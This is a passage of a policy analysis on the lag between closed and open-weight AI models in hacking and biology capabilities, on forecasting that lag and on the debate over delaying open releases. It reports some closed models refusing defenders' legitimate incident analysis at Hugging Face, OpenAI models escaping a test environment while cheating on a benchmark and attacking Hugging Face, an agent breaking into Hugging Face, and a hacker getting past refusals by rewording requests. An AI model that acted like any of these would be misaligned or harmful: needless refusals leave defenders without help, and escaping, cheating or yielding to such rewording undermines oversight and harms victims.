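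Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could now do this work. The three Epoch AI researchers aimed to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It succeeded if it produced a working exploit, which here meant a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

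GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the price of one more attack for someone who already has a working set-up, and a beginner would probably spend more on the first. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

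The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome browser, but it failed. They don't regard the failure as strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

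The result is still bad news for the timing of patches. Mozilla had moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates by June, well before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and all six autumn versions were still vulnerable. An attacker who needs at most two days has several days to spare in a weekly cycle, and weeks to spare against an organisation that takes 43 days. Attackers in general are already quick. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

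The lag can provide time to change how patching works, but it does not help with each new flaw separately. Once a capable open-weight model is available, every public fix starts a new race that lasts hours or days, whether the lag was six months or zero. So b in the inequality should be the time needed to change how patching works. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and that they shorten the wait between test versions and general release. A software company might manage that in weeks, but getting thousands of organisations to install updates within days would take much longer.

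### Which plans a vanishing lag would change

The table below applies the same sum to each kind of defence. Each entry is the time people would spend unprotected after an open-weight model gained the capability. The sum keeps the illustrative three months for recognition and decision, assumes no forecast, and takes the lead times from the table above.

| Defence and its lead time | Lag of five months | Lag of six weeks | Lag of zero |
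|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one flaw across an organisation, 43 days | none | 2.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Order under existing law, 180 days | 3.9 months | 7.4 months | 8.9 months |
| Vaccine up to first authorisation, 11 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 14 months |
| Replacing air traffic control systems, 12 years 8 months | 150 months | 153.5 months | 155 months |

An air traffic control system takes more than 12 years to replace, so a five-month lag is too short to protect it, and losing the lag makes the unprotected period only about 3% longer. Patching would be finished within the five months, but without the lag it would finish more than four months late.

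In absolute terms the slow defences lose slightly more, five months against 4.4, and an attack during those extra months would do just as much harm. The larger difference is in when planners should start. Work on a defence that takes years should already have started, whatever the lag, because waiting for a closed model to show the capability would make the defence years late. Planners whose defence takes weeks or a few months could reasonably wait for an evaluation trigger when the lag was five months, but with no lag they too have to start on the basis of a forecast.

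With six weeks' warning, a few defences could still wait for the trigger. If testers disclosed a capability within two weeks and officials had already approved the response, four weeks would remain to carry it out. That is long enough for an automatic Windows update, but the median organisation takes 43 days.

Some forecasts will be wrong, so people who start early will sometimes pay for a defence against a capability that arrives years later or not at all. Waiting for a trigger mostly avoids this expense. Early spending is easiest to justify for defences that are useful anyway, such as faster patching, which also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

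## Deciding whether the lag is worth preserving

If a defence takes longer than the warning allows, planners can start it earlier or try to lengthen the warning by slowing the spread of dangerous models. Slowing the spread also has drawbacks, and people who take the risks seriously disagree about whether the extra time justifies them. The argument became very public in July 2026, when much of the technology industry defended open release after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

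### The case for open weights

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla, the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The list closed with more than 270 signatories, by Microsoft's count, and Anthropic was not among them.

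Much of the letter concerns competition, prices and customers' freedom to change suppliers. On security, the signatories argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails or someone breaches it, so relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also expect many independent teams to find and repair more flaws than a few developers would. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They do not address whether a delay of some months would be acceptable.

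Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), made a similar argument in an internal memo. He wrote that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan start instead with what restriction would require. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that people will misuse AI but doubt that governments can keep a capability scarce. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it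 did because enriched uranium is hard to do without. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where publicly available models are at most a few months behind. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and eventually perhaps the publication of research.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a society that relies on restriction would be badly exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. But they regard testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time.

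### The case for keeping a lag

UK AISI values the lag because it gives time to prepare. It does not call for a ban on open weights, and it lists their benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

Toner values delay but rejects indefinite restriction, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want less than they appear to. When she presses them, they often favour delaying open releases by a year or two while defenders adapt, which she considers close to her own view. However, that delay is several times longer than the lags measured in 2026, so it would require new restrictions.

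Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for lasting restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want technology that mainly helps defenders to spread widely, but would restrict technology that helps attackers cause catastrophes, including AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. One of their proposals is an international agreement never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

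They don't expect to keep such models from rival superpowers. They think security strong enough to stop the best state spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers American companies depend on. They aim to stop terrorists, who they think are far more likely than states to make biological weapons, so they consider public release potentially much more dangerous than theft by a rival government.

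Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the industry letter on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and that threat is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

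To address misuse, Amodei wants to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He also wants limits on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse. In biology, he expects attackers to have a strong advantage.

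These positions are closer than the public dispute suggested. Amodei rejects a ban, and Kapoor and Narayanan can accept tests before release. But a mandatory test is useful only if failing it has consequences. If an open-weight model fails and its developer cannot make it safe, the obvious consequence is to delay or withhold the weights. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the few models that fail the tests.

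### Who profits from each answer

Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its view. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else can offer, and both were preparing to go public. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the only reason to ban strong open-weight models may be to protect those companies' high prices. Amodei denies that motive. Tang benefits from openness too, since Z.ai's models have spread around the world largely because they are free. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, one of the letter's first signatories.

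Income does not always predict a company's position, since OpenAI signed the letter. Commey models release decisions by separating a developer's profit from the public's welfare, and finds that private incentives can lead a developer to restrict a model too much or too little. A company that sells access may restrict it too much, because the company keeps the revenue while the harm falls on defenders who go without. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commercial motives are therefore a reason to check each side's claims against evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

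### Whether equal access helps defenders or attackers

The history of cybersecurity partly supports the case for openness. Fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this partly to defenders' deeper access to the systems they test. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once took down leading shopping sites and search engines.

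A fuzzer finds the flaw, but someone still has to fix it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of the economics of software flaws, points out that open-weight models replace access fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking. A cheap model that reports many false flaws may save money on the search but waste more on verification. Once a fix exists, organisations have to install it, which often takes weeks. Defenders in critical sectors also need tools they can rely on, while attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows these defenders down.

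Experiments have not settled whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on live contests in which AI agents attacked other systems and defended their own. When defenders had to keep their services running, attack and defence showed no statistically significant difference in success. That result counts against an inevitable advantage for attackers, but it doesn't prove that the sides are equal. A contest team can also install a fix far faster than a hospital can. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance might favour attackers in the short term.

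The lag is probably worth more to some organisations than to others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with weak security, starts from the finding that there are more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If that is right, attackers' limited time has been protecting many badly defended organisations, and cheap, capable models would remove that protection. A browser maker that can update millions of computers automatically is much better placed. Even Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make an exception for frequently updated software such as Chrome.

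One incident directly supports the letter's claim that defenders need open models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to use hosted closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. No stolen credentials left the company's systems during this analysis. Fortune later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

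The incident shows that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but not that the model must match the frontier, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier in hacking ability and was still good enough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that open source is the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already have. The company's own disclosure is more cautious and does not present the refusals as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. As alternatives to public release, Commey suggests that an operator of critical infrastructure could keep a private, approved copy of a model, or that a provider could create an emergency mode for identified responders.

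A lag also gives some defenders a temporary advantage, because they can use a closed model that is better than anything attackers can download. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort. The advantage does little for a small clinic that has neither access to the best model nor staff to use it.

Commey's model can help to separate the groups. Suppose a group would find a substitute for a withheld model at an average rate of λ per year, and the model's usefulness to that group is q. Releasing it immediately raises the group's expected capability t years later by

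ΔC = q × e^(−λt).

With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers would wait about 1.05 years on average without a release, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone, release adds more to the defenders' expected capability after one year (0.50q) than to the sophisticated attackers' (0.39q). Amateur attackers gain the most, nearly the full q, because they have almost no other route to the capability. But their gain is this large only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model. If another developer does so after five months, withholding the first model delays the amateurs by five months at most.

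In biology, the two sides disagree mainly about how much a model helps an attacker. Amodei argues, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, that defences such as vaccines take much longer to create than a new pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skill. They want to place barriers at those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This supports building defences that work whoever has the model, but it is no reason to think that a downloadable model with expert knowledge of virology would help defenders as much as attackers.

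Different evidence would be persuasive in each field. For cybersecurity, researchers could follow hospitals and small firms after a major open-weight release and compare how quickly they fix flaws with how quickly break-ins rise. If the fixes came faster, the case for delay would be much weaker. For biology, the case would also be much weaker if a well-run trial found that novices with an unrestricted model did no better in the laboratory than novices without one. A large improvement would strengthen the case. Amodei wants to use tests before release to answer such questions, but these tests measure only how much a model helps an attacker, not how quickly defenders will respond, such as how fast a country will distribute a vaccine.

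### Whether a delay can hold across borders

A capability becomes public when the first developer anywhere publishes it. If developers 1 to n would release equivalent weights at times t_1 to t_n, the date that matters is

t_open = min(t_1, t_2, …, t_n).

Restricting one developer delays public access to a capability only if that developer would have been the first to publish a model with it, and only until another developer does. In 2026, restricting only American developers would often have caused no delay. For example, blocking Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, would not have delayed public access to its level of general ability, because the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it.

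Neither the American nor the Chinese government can enforce a delay alone. As Commey notes, American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services apply to companies offering them in China and give officials no way to recall copies abroad. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that dangerous models can't be kept from criminals and that governments should focus on securing systems.

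China could nevertheless choose to lengthen the lag. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that officials in Beijing were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, such limits would probably delay foreign attackers more than any American ban would, but they would also take those models away from foreign defenders. China's policy has been to promote open-source AI abroad, so a change of course is far from certain.

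Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that rivals can cooperate when both fear the same terrorists. They cite past American cooperation with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree to limited measures against biological weapons because they are in its own interest. The record is mixed, since the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. A ban on publishing weights would in one respect be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, because everyone can see a model that is available to download, whereas a secret laboratory can stay hidden for years. An anonymous leak would still defeat the agreement, and inspectors might never find out who was responsible.

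The two camps also disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, while Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has nothing comparable. Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed capabilities largely resolves this, because chips are a bottleneck at the frontier but limit access to any fixed capability less over time. A delay of months is therefore plausible, but a permanent one is very doubtful.

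Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, when protesters printed forbidden code on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually reversed those controls. The comparison fits copying weights better than running them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so not everyone who might misuse a published model of that size could run it immediately. But smaller models with similar abilities usually follow.

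A planner could test these claims by tracking the lag separately for each dangerous capability. If the lag for one capability grew after several countries restricted it, while the lag for unrestricted capabilities stayed the same, sceptics should accept that delay is enforceable. If a small developer with modest hardware reached the restricted level anyway, supporters of lasting nonproliferation should give up that goal for that capability.

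### Weighing concentrated control against misuse

Even if a delay held and hindered attackers more than defenders, it would leave powerful models in the hands of a few companies and the governments that regulate them. When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026, security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos urged the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). All the users had depended on access that one order could remove, and the industry letter warned about this kind of dependence a month later.

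Closed models can also cause harm directly. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI's investigation found that a research model it had never released was mainly responsible. Safeguards on hosted models also don't reliably stop criminals. Uren describes a hacker of limited skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests in total, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request and claiming to have permission.

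Open-weight models have also been misused. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that a search of Hugging Face finds about 7,000 models that users have altered to remove safeguards. He also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders prefer open-source models for producing images of child sexual abuse because they can work offline, where nobody can detect them. But Casper also believes that open-weight models spread power and make valuable safety research possible, and that this may be necessary for a good future with AI.

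These harms are hard to put on one scale, but Commey shows what a comparison would require. Take the case in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so that withholding yours no longer affects it. Open release with safeguards is then better than permanent control if

b + h − m > ρ × I.

- b is the yearly gain in ordinary benefits, such as privacy and competition.
- h is the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model.
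- m is the yearly harm from additional amateur misuse.
- I is the expected one-off loss that arises because nobody can recall the weights.
- ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future year counts than the present one.

At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.35, an irreversible loss (I) of 100 units outweighs any net yearly gain below 35 units. Someone who fears that a model could help start a pandemic will give I a very high value, much higher than someone who trusts DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent one. The two can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every other value.

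Commey also compared release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when assumed amateur misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. That share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness went from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest. The inputs are invented, so these figures aren't probabilities. They suggest that measuring the lag better will not be enough to end the dispute, because the answer depends at least as much on how much misuse people expect and how highly they value openness.

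A short delay limits both companies' exclusive control and the public's loss of benefit to a matter of months. That favours a temporary delay for the few models with plausible catastrophic uses. The main political risk is that a licensing system built to enforce the delay will outlast it, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear. A legal expiry date and a right of appeal would partly address this. The case for open release would grow stronger if providers regularly refused legitimate security work or left small organisations waiting for permission. Repeated serious attacks that depended on downloaded models, and that a hosted service would have blocked, would strengthen the case for delay.

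### Agreement on resilience

Both camps want more investment in defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls on governments and businesses to fund shared defensive data, attack simulators and testing tools. Semafor reports that the alliance also wants to pair openness with strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation. On the other side, UK AISI repeats official advice to improve basic security and use AI in defence, and Toner wants large programmes in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

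Agreement has produced little government action. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting almost alone can restrict a few AI companies. A restriction may therefore look like progress even if nobody uses the extra time. Officials who propose a delay should be able to say which defence the delay is for, who will build that defence and when it will be ready.

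## Using closed models to forecast what open models will do

Officials who name a defence and a completion date need to estimate when the danger will arrive, and closed models can help. If a closed model gains a skill in April and open-weight models usually follow five months later, the defence should be ready by September.

### How to make the forecast

The forecaster records the date when a closed model first meets a stated standard, then adds the shortest and longest plausible lags for that kind of skill:

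t_closed + L_short ≤ t_open ≤ t_closed + L_long.

The forecaster then publishes the standard, the two dates, and the probability that an open-weight model will meet the standard between those dates, so that others can check the forecast later. Anyone setting a deadline for a defence should use the earlier date.

The lag used in a forecast must be measured on the same kind of skill as the one being forecast. UK AISI warns that its hacking results support no inference about other capabilities. The forecast must also start from the same event as the lag. AISI measures its lag of four to seven months from a model's release. It reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved its Zero Energy range, but the model was already out by 23 October, when Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* compared a new model with it. The forecast for open models should therefore run from late February to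 late May 2027, or slightly earlier. Counting from the date of AISI's report would instead give April to July 2027.

A second forecast can estimate when ordinary people will be able to run such a model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological weapons. A week later Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, called the release an early sign that models with the same ability would become widely available. Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that Anthropic had no secret technique, so other developers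 would catch up as they gathered enough data and chips, and some would publish their weights.

Adler expected this to take months but gave no date. The article's main precedent was DeepSeek, which had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's preview. Adding four months to the release date of Opus 4 gives late September 2025.

There is too little evidence to say whether that date was right. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI tested its hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but none of these tests directly measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Better evidence came after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI found that on biology tasks it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had therefore probably passed Opus 4, which was by then 13 months old. The Next Web reported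 that GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

Open-weight models therefore probably reached the level of Opus 4 at some point in those 13 months. This estimate is hard to narrow because "could not rule out" describes the limits of Anthropic's tests rather than a standard that another model can meet. A forecast that named a score on a fixed set of laboratory problems would have been easier to check.

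The warning was still useful to people who could act on it without a date. A team that began improving DNA screening in May 2025 would have been about a year ahead of one that waited for a test of GLM-5.2. Adler acknowledged that obtaining materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, which would reduce the danger.

### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and hacking

The second case is easier to check. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months).

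Three estimates of the lag give three different forecasts for open-weight models:

- A post on the forum LessWrong, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, asked whether open-weight models were really six to nine months behind. If so, they would match Mythos Preview between 7 October 2026 and 7 January 2027.
- Citizen Hacker's *The Metric*, an anonymous tracker, found that the time open-weight models took to match a given score on a coding test had fallen from 440 days to 106. Adding 106 days gives 22 July 2026.
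- UK AISI's range of four to seven months, published in July, gives 7 August to 7 November 2026.

The table shows what happened on three hacking tests.

| Level reached by Mythos Preview | Open-weight result | Weights published | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed The Last Ones | Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts | Late July | 3.6 months |
| 83.1% on CyberGym | GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% | Late August | 4.7 months |
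| 57.2% on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% | Late August | Just short after 4.7 months |

Anyone who prepared for October was about ten weeks late for the first result and about six weeks late for the second. UK AISI's range was more accurate. GLM-5.3 came out within it, and Kimi K3 came out only 11 days before it began. The tracker's date was the closest for Kimi K3, but that was partly luck, because the tracker's lag was based on coding rather than hacking.

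UK AISI had been less confident in its range than this result might suggest. It warned that one could not predict from past lags whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight developers had stayed on their old trend, they would have needed about seven more months to match a model that was seven months ahead of schedule, and UK AISI's range would have started in March 2027.

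Instead, open-weight models made their own jump in capability. Z.ai expected its new training to improve only the model's ability to find flaws, according to a summary on the website Tabbit, but as training increased, the model also became much better at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 later produced the working Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's experiment.

The ExploitBench comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's performance. According to its *GLM-5.3* page, Z.ai credited the model with everything it achieved across three revisions of each task, which is more generous than averaging single attempts.

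Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how quickly the skill kept spreading. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights in November, about seven months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, but those had also improved since April.

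### Why these forecasts fail

An open-weight model can match closed models in one skill and trail them in a closely related one. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who relied on that result would conclude that open models had almost caught up. Hacking also involves separate skills. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but much weaker evidence that it was better at finding them. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Open models may have had little or no lag on that narrower task.

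Copying may partly explain the difference between skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak exploit results fit the American allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. A closed model with filters against hacking would give a copier few examples of that skill to learn from.

A benchmark also becomes a poor measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones once the best models score near its maximum. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its tasks describe the flaw too vaguely to be solved. GLM-5.3's narrow win there is therefore weak evidence of how much lag remains. On ExploitGym, where models still have room to improve, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours, while Claude Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293, according to Tabbit.

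The start date can be wrong too. Adler pointed out that another company might already have had a model as capable as Opus 4 without announcing it. A usual delay between training and release doesn't distort the forecast, because lags measured from release to release already include it. But if a closed developer keeps a model secret for much longer than usual, open-weight developers may be close behind by the time the public hears of it. A developer can also miss a capability in its own model, and Adler doubted that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 to its limits.

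If an open-weight model is the first to reach a capability, there is no earlier closed model to forecast from. Citizen Hacker believed this had already happened in hacking, because the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch AI later used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which puts it ahead of GLM-5.1. One disputed score is not enough to conclude that the lag between closed and open models has gone.

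According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that are better at hacking than the best existing models, so it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the company's exploit tasks, and removing it lowered the released model's score by less than ten percentage points. Moonshot's published percentages would all fit a test of just 21 tasks, in which case the difference is two tasks. Someone with suitable data could also try to train the missing skill back in. The policy binds only Moonshot, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the version Moonshot released.

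Even with an accurate forecast, we can't be sure how much harm will follow. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* raises the question of how much important software people can fix during months of private access to Mythos, and what will never get fixed. Repeated attacks may also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts at that price would cost under $500.

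### What can give notice when the lag is zero

If there is no lag between closed and open models, planners must get all their warning from what they can observe before any model with the capability is released. The main sources are trends across generations of models, tests during training, evaluators inside the companies, and tests shortly before release.

**Trends.** These can give the longest notice, and they work whichever developer gets there first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months, which AISI treats as an upper bound on the doubling time. If models can now complete tasks of length h, the time until they can complete tasks of length H is about

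8 × log₂(H / h) months.

Suppose models can manage five-hour tasks and the dangerous task takes 20 hours. Models would need two doublings to reach it, which gives 16 months' notice. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's would cut that to nine months, or to three if the jump were at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. A planner should therefore treat the date the trend predicts as the late end of the range.

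A jump also makes the next forecast harder. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's index of general ability. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, progress reached 67.4 points a year. The second figure rests on a single two-month jump, so it would be a poor basis for a year-long forecast, but defenders who ignore it could again prepare too late.

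The usefulness of a forecast also depends on the choice of test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving tasks a few months later, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. Scores of zero don't show whether a model is close to its first success. The Last Ones is more useful for forecasting because testers count the steps a model completes before it gets stuck.

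In biology, trends did give some warning of Opus 4. AISI first saw models write feasible laboratory instructions in late 2024, about half a year before Anthropic's announcement. It graded the instructions with other AI models and confirmed some of them in a laboratory. In a separate AISI study, people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet.

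**Early checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Testing one can reveal a dangerous skill before training ends, but the finished model may be much stronger. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version given to defenders through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, was about four months of progress ahead of that checkpoint. AISI at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete an industrial cyber range called Cooling Tower. The April version completed it in three of ten attempts, so the first result probably came from the earlier checkpoint.

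A dangerous result at a checkpoint is a reason to act, but a safe one doesn't rule out danger in the finished model. The warning time would be the rest of the training plus the wait before release, probably some months for a large closed model. It could be much shorter for a model like K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training the existing Kimi K3 further.

**Evaluators inside the companies.** In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI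 can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators who see a model when its training ends could give warning for the whole period before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that period at 114 days, or 3.7 months, for the model behind Claude Fable 5. If an open-weight model of equal ability appeared on the day the closed model was released, defenders would have those 3.7 months to prepare. In the earlier calculation, patching one flaw across an organisation took 4.4 months, including a month for officials to recognise the danger. If evaluators warned officials at once, patching would take 3.4 months and finish shortly before the open-weight model appeared. If publication of the warning were delayed by two weeks, patching would finish too late.

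Agreements with evaluators should therefore specify how soon the evaluators may privately warn governments and critical defenders, as well as when they may publish. The current agreements also cover only two American companies, neither of which publishes the strongest open-weight models. These agreements would give no direct warning of a secret advance at Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

**Tests shortly before release.** The US framework for pre-release access gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Open-weight developers have recently given outsiders less time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before its deadline for publishing the weights. Testing uses up part of this time. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results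 on 23 July, four days before the weights were due for release. Adler suggested a legal minimum testing period for leading models, which would at least make this notice predictable.

| Indicator | Likely notice before open weights appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trend across generations | Several months to more than a year | A sudden jump can bring the date forward by many months |
| Early checkpoint | Probably some months for a large closed model | The finished model may be much stronger |
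| Evaluators inside a company | Up to about 3.7 months, judging by Fable 5 | They may have to delay or limit their warning |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days | Too short for most defences |
| Hosted release before the weights | About two weeks or less | Testing may use up most of the time |

Only trends give enough notice to start a defence that takes six months or more. Planners can use the later indicators to correct the forecast date and decide when to carry out steps they have already prepared. For instance, an automatic software update could still go out after a hosted release if the engineers had finished it and somebody had the authority to send it.

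## Preparing cyber defences before open models catch up

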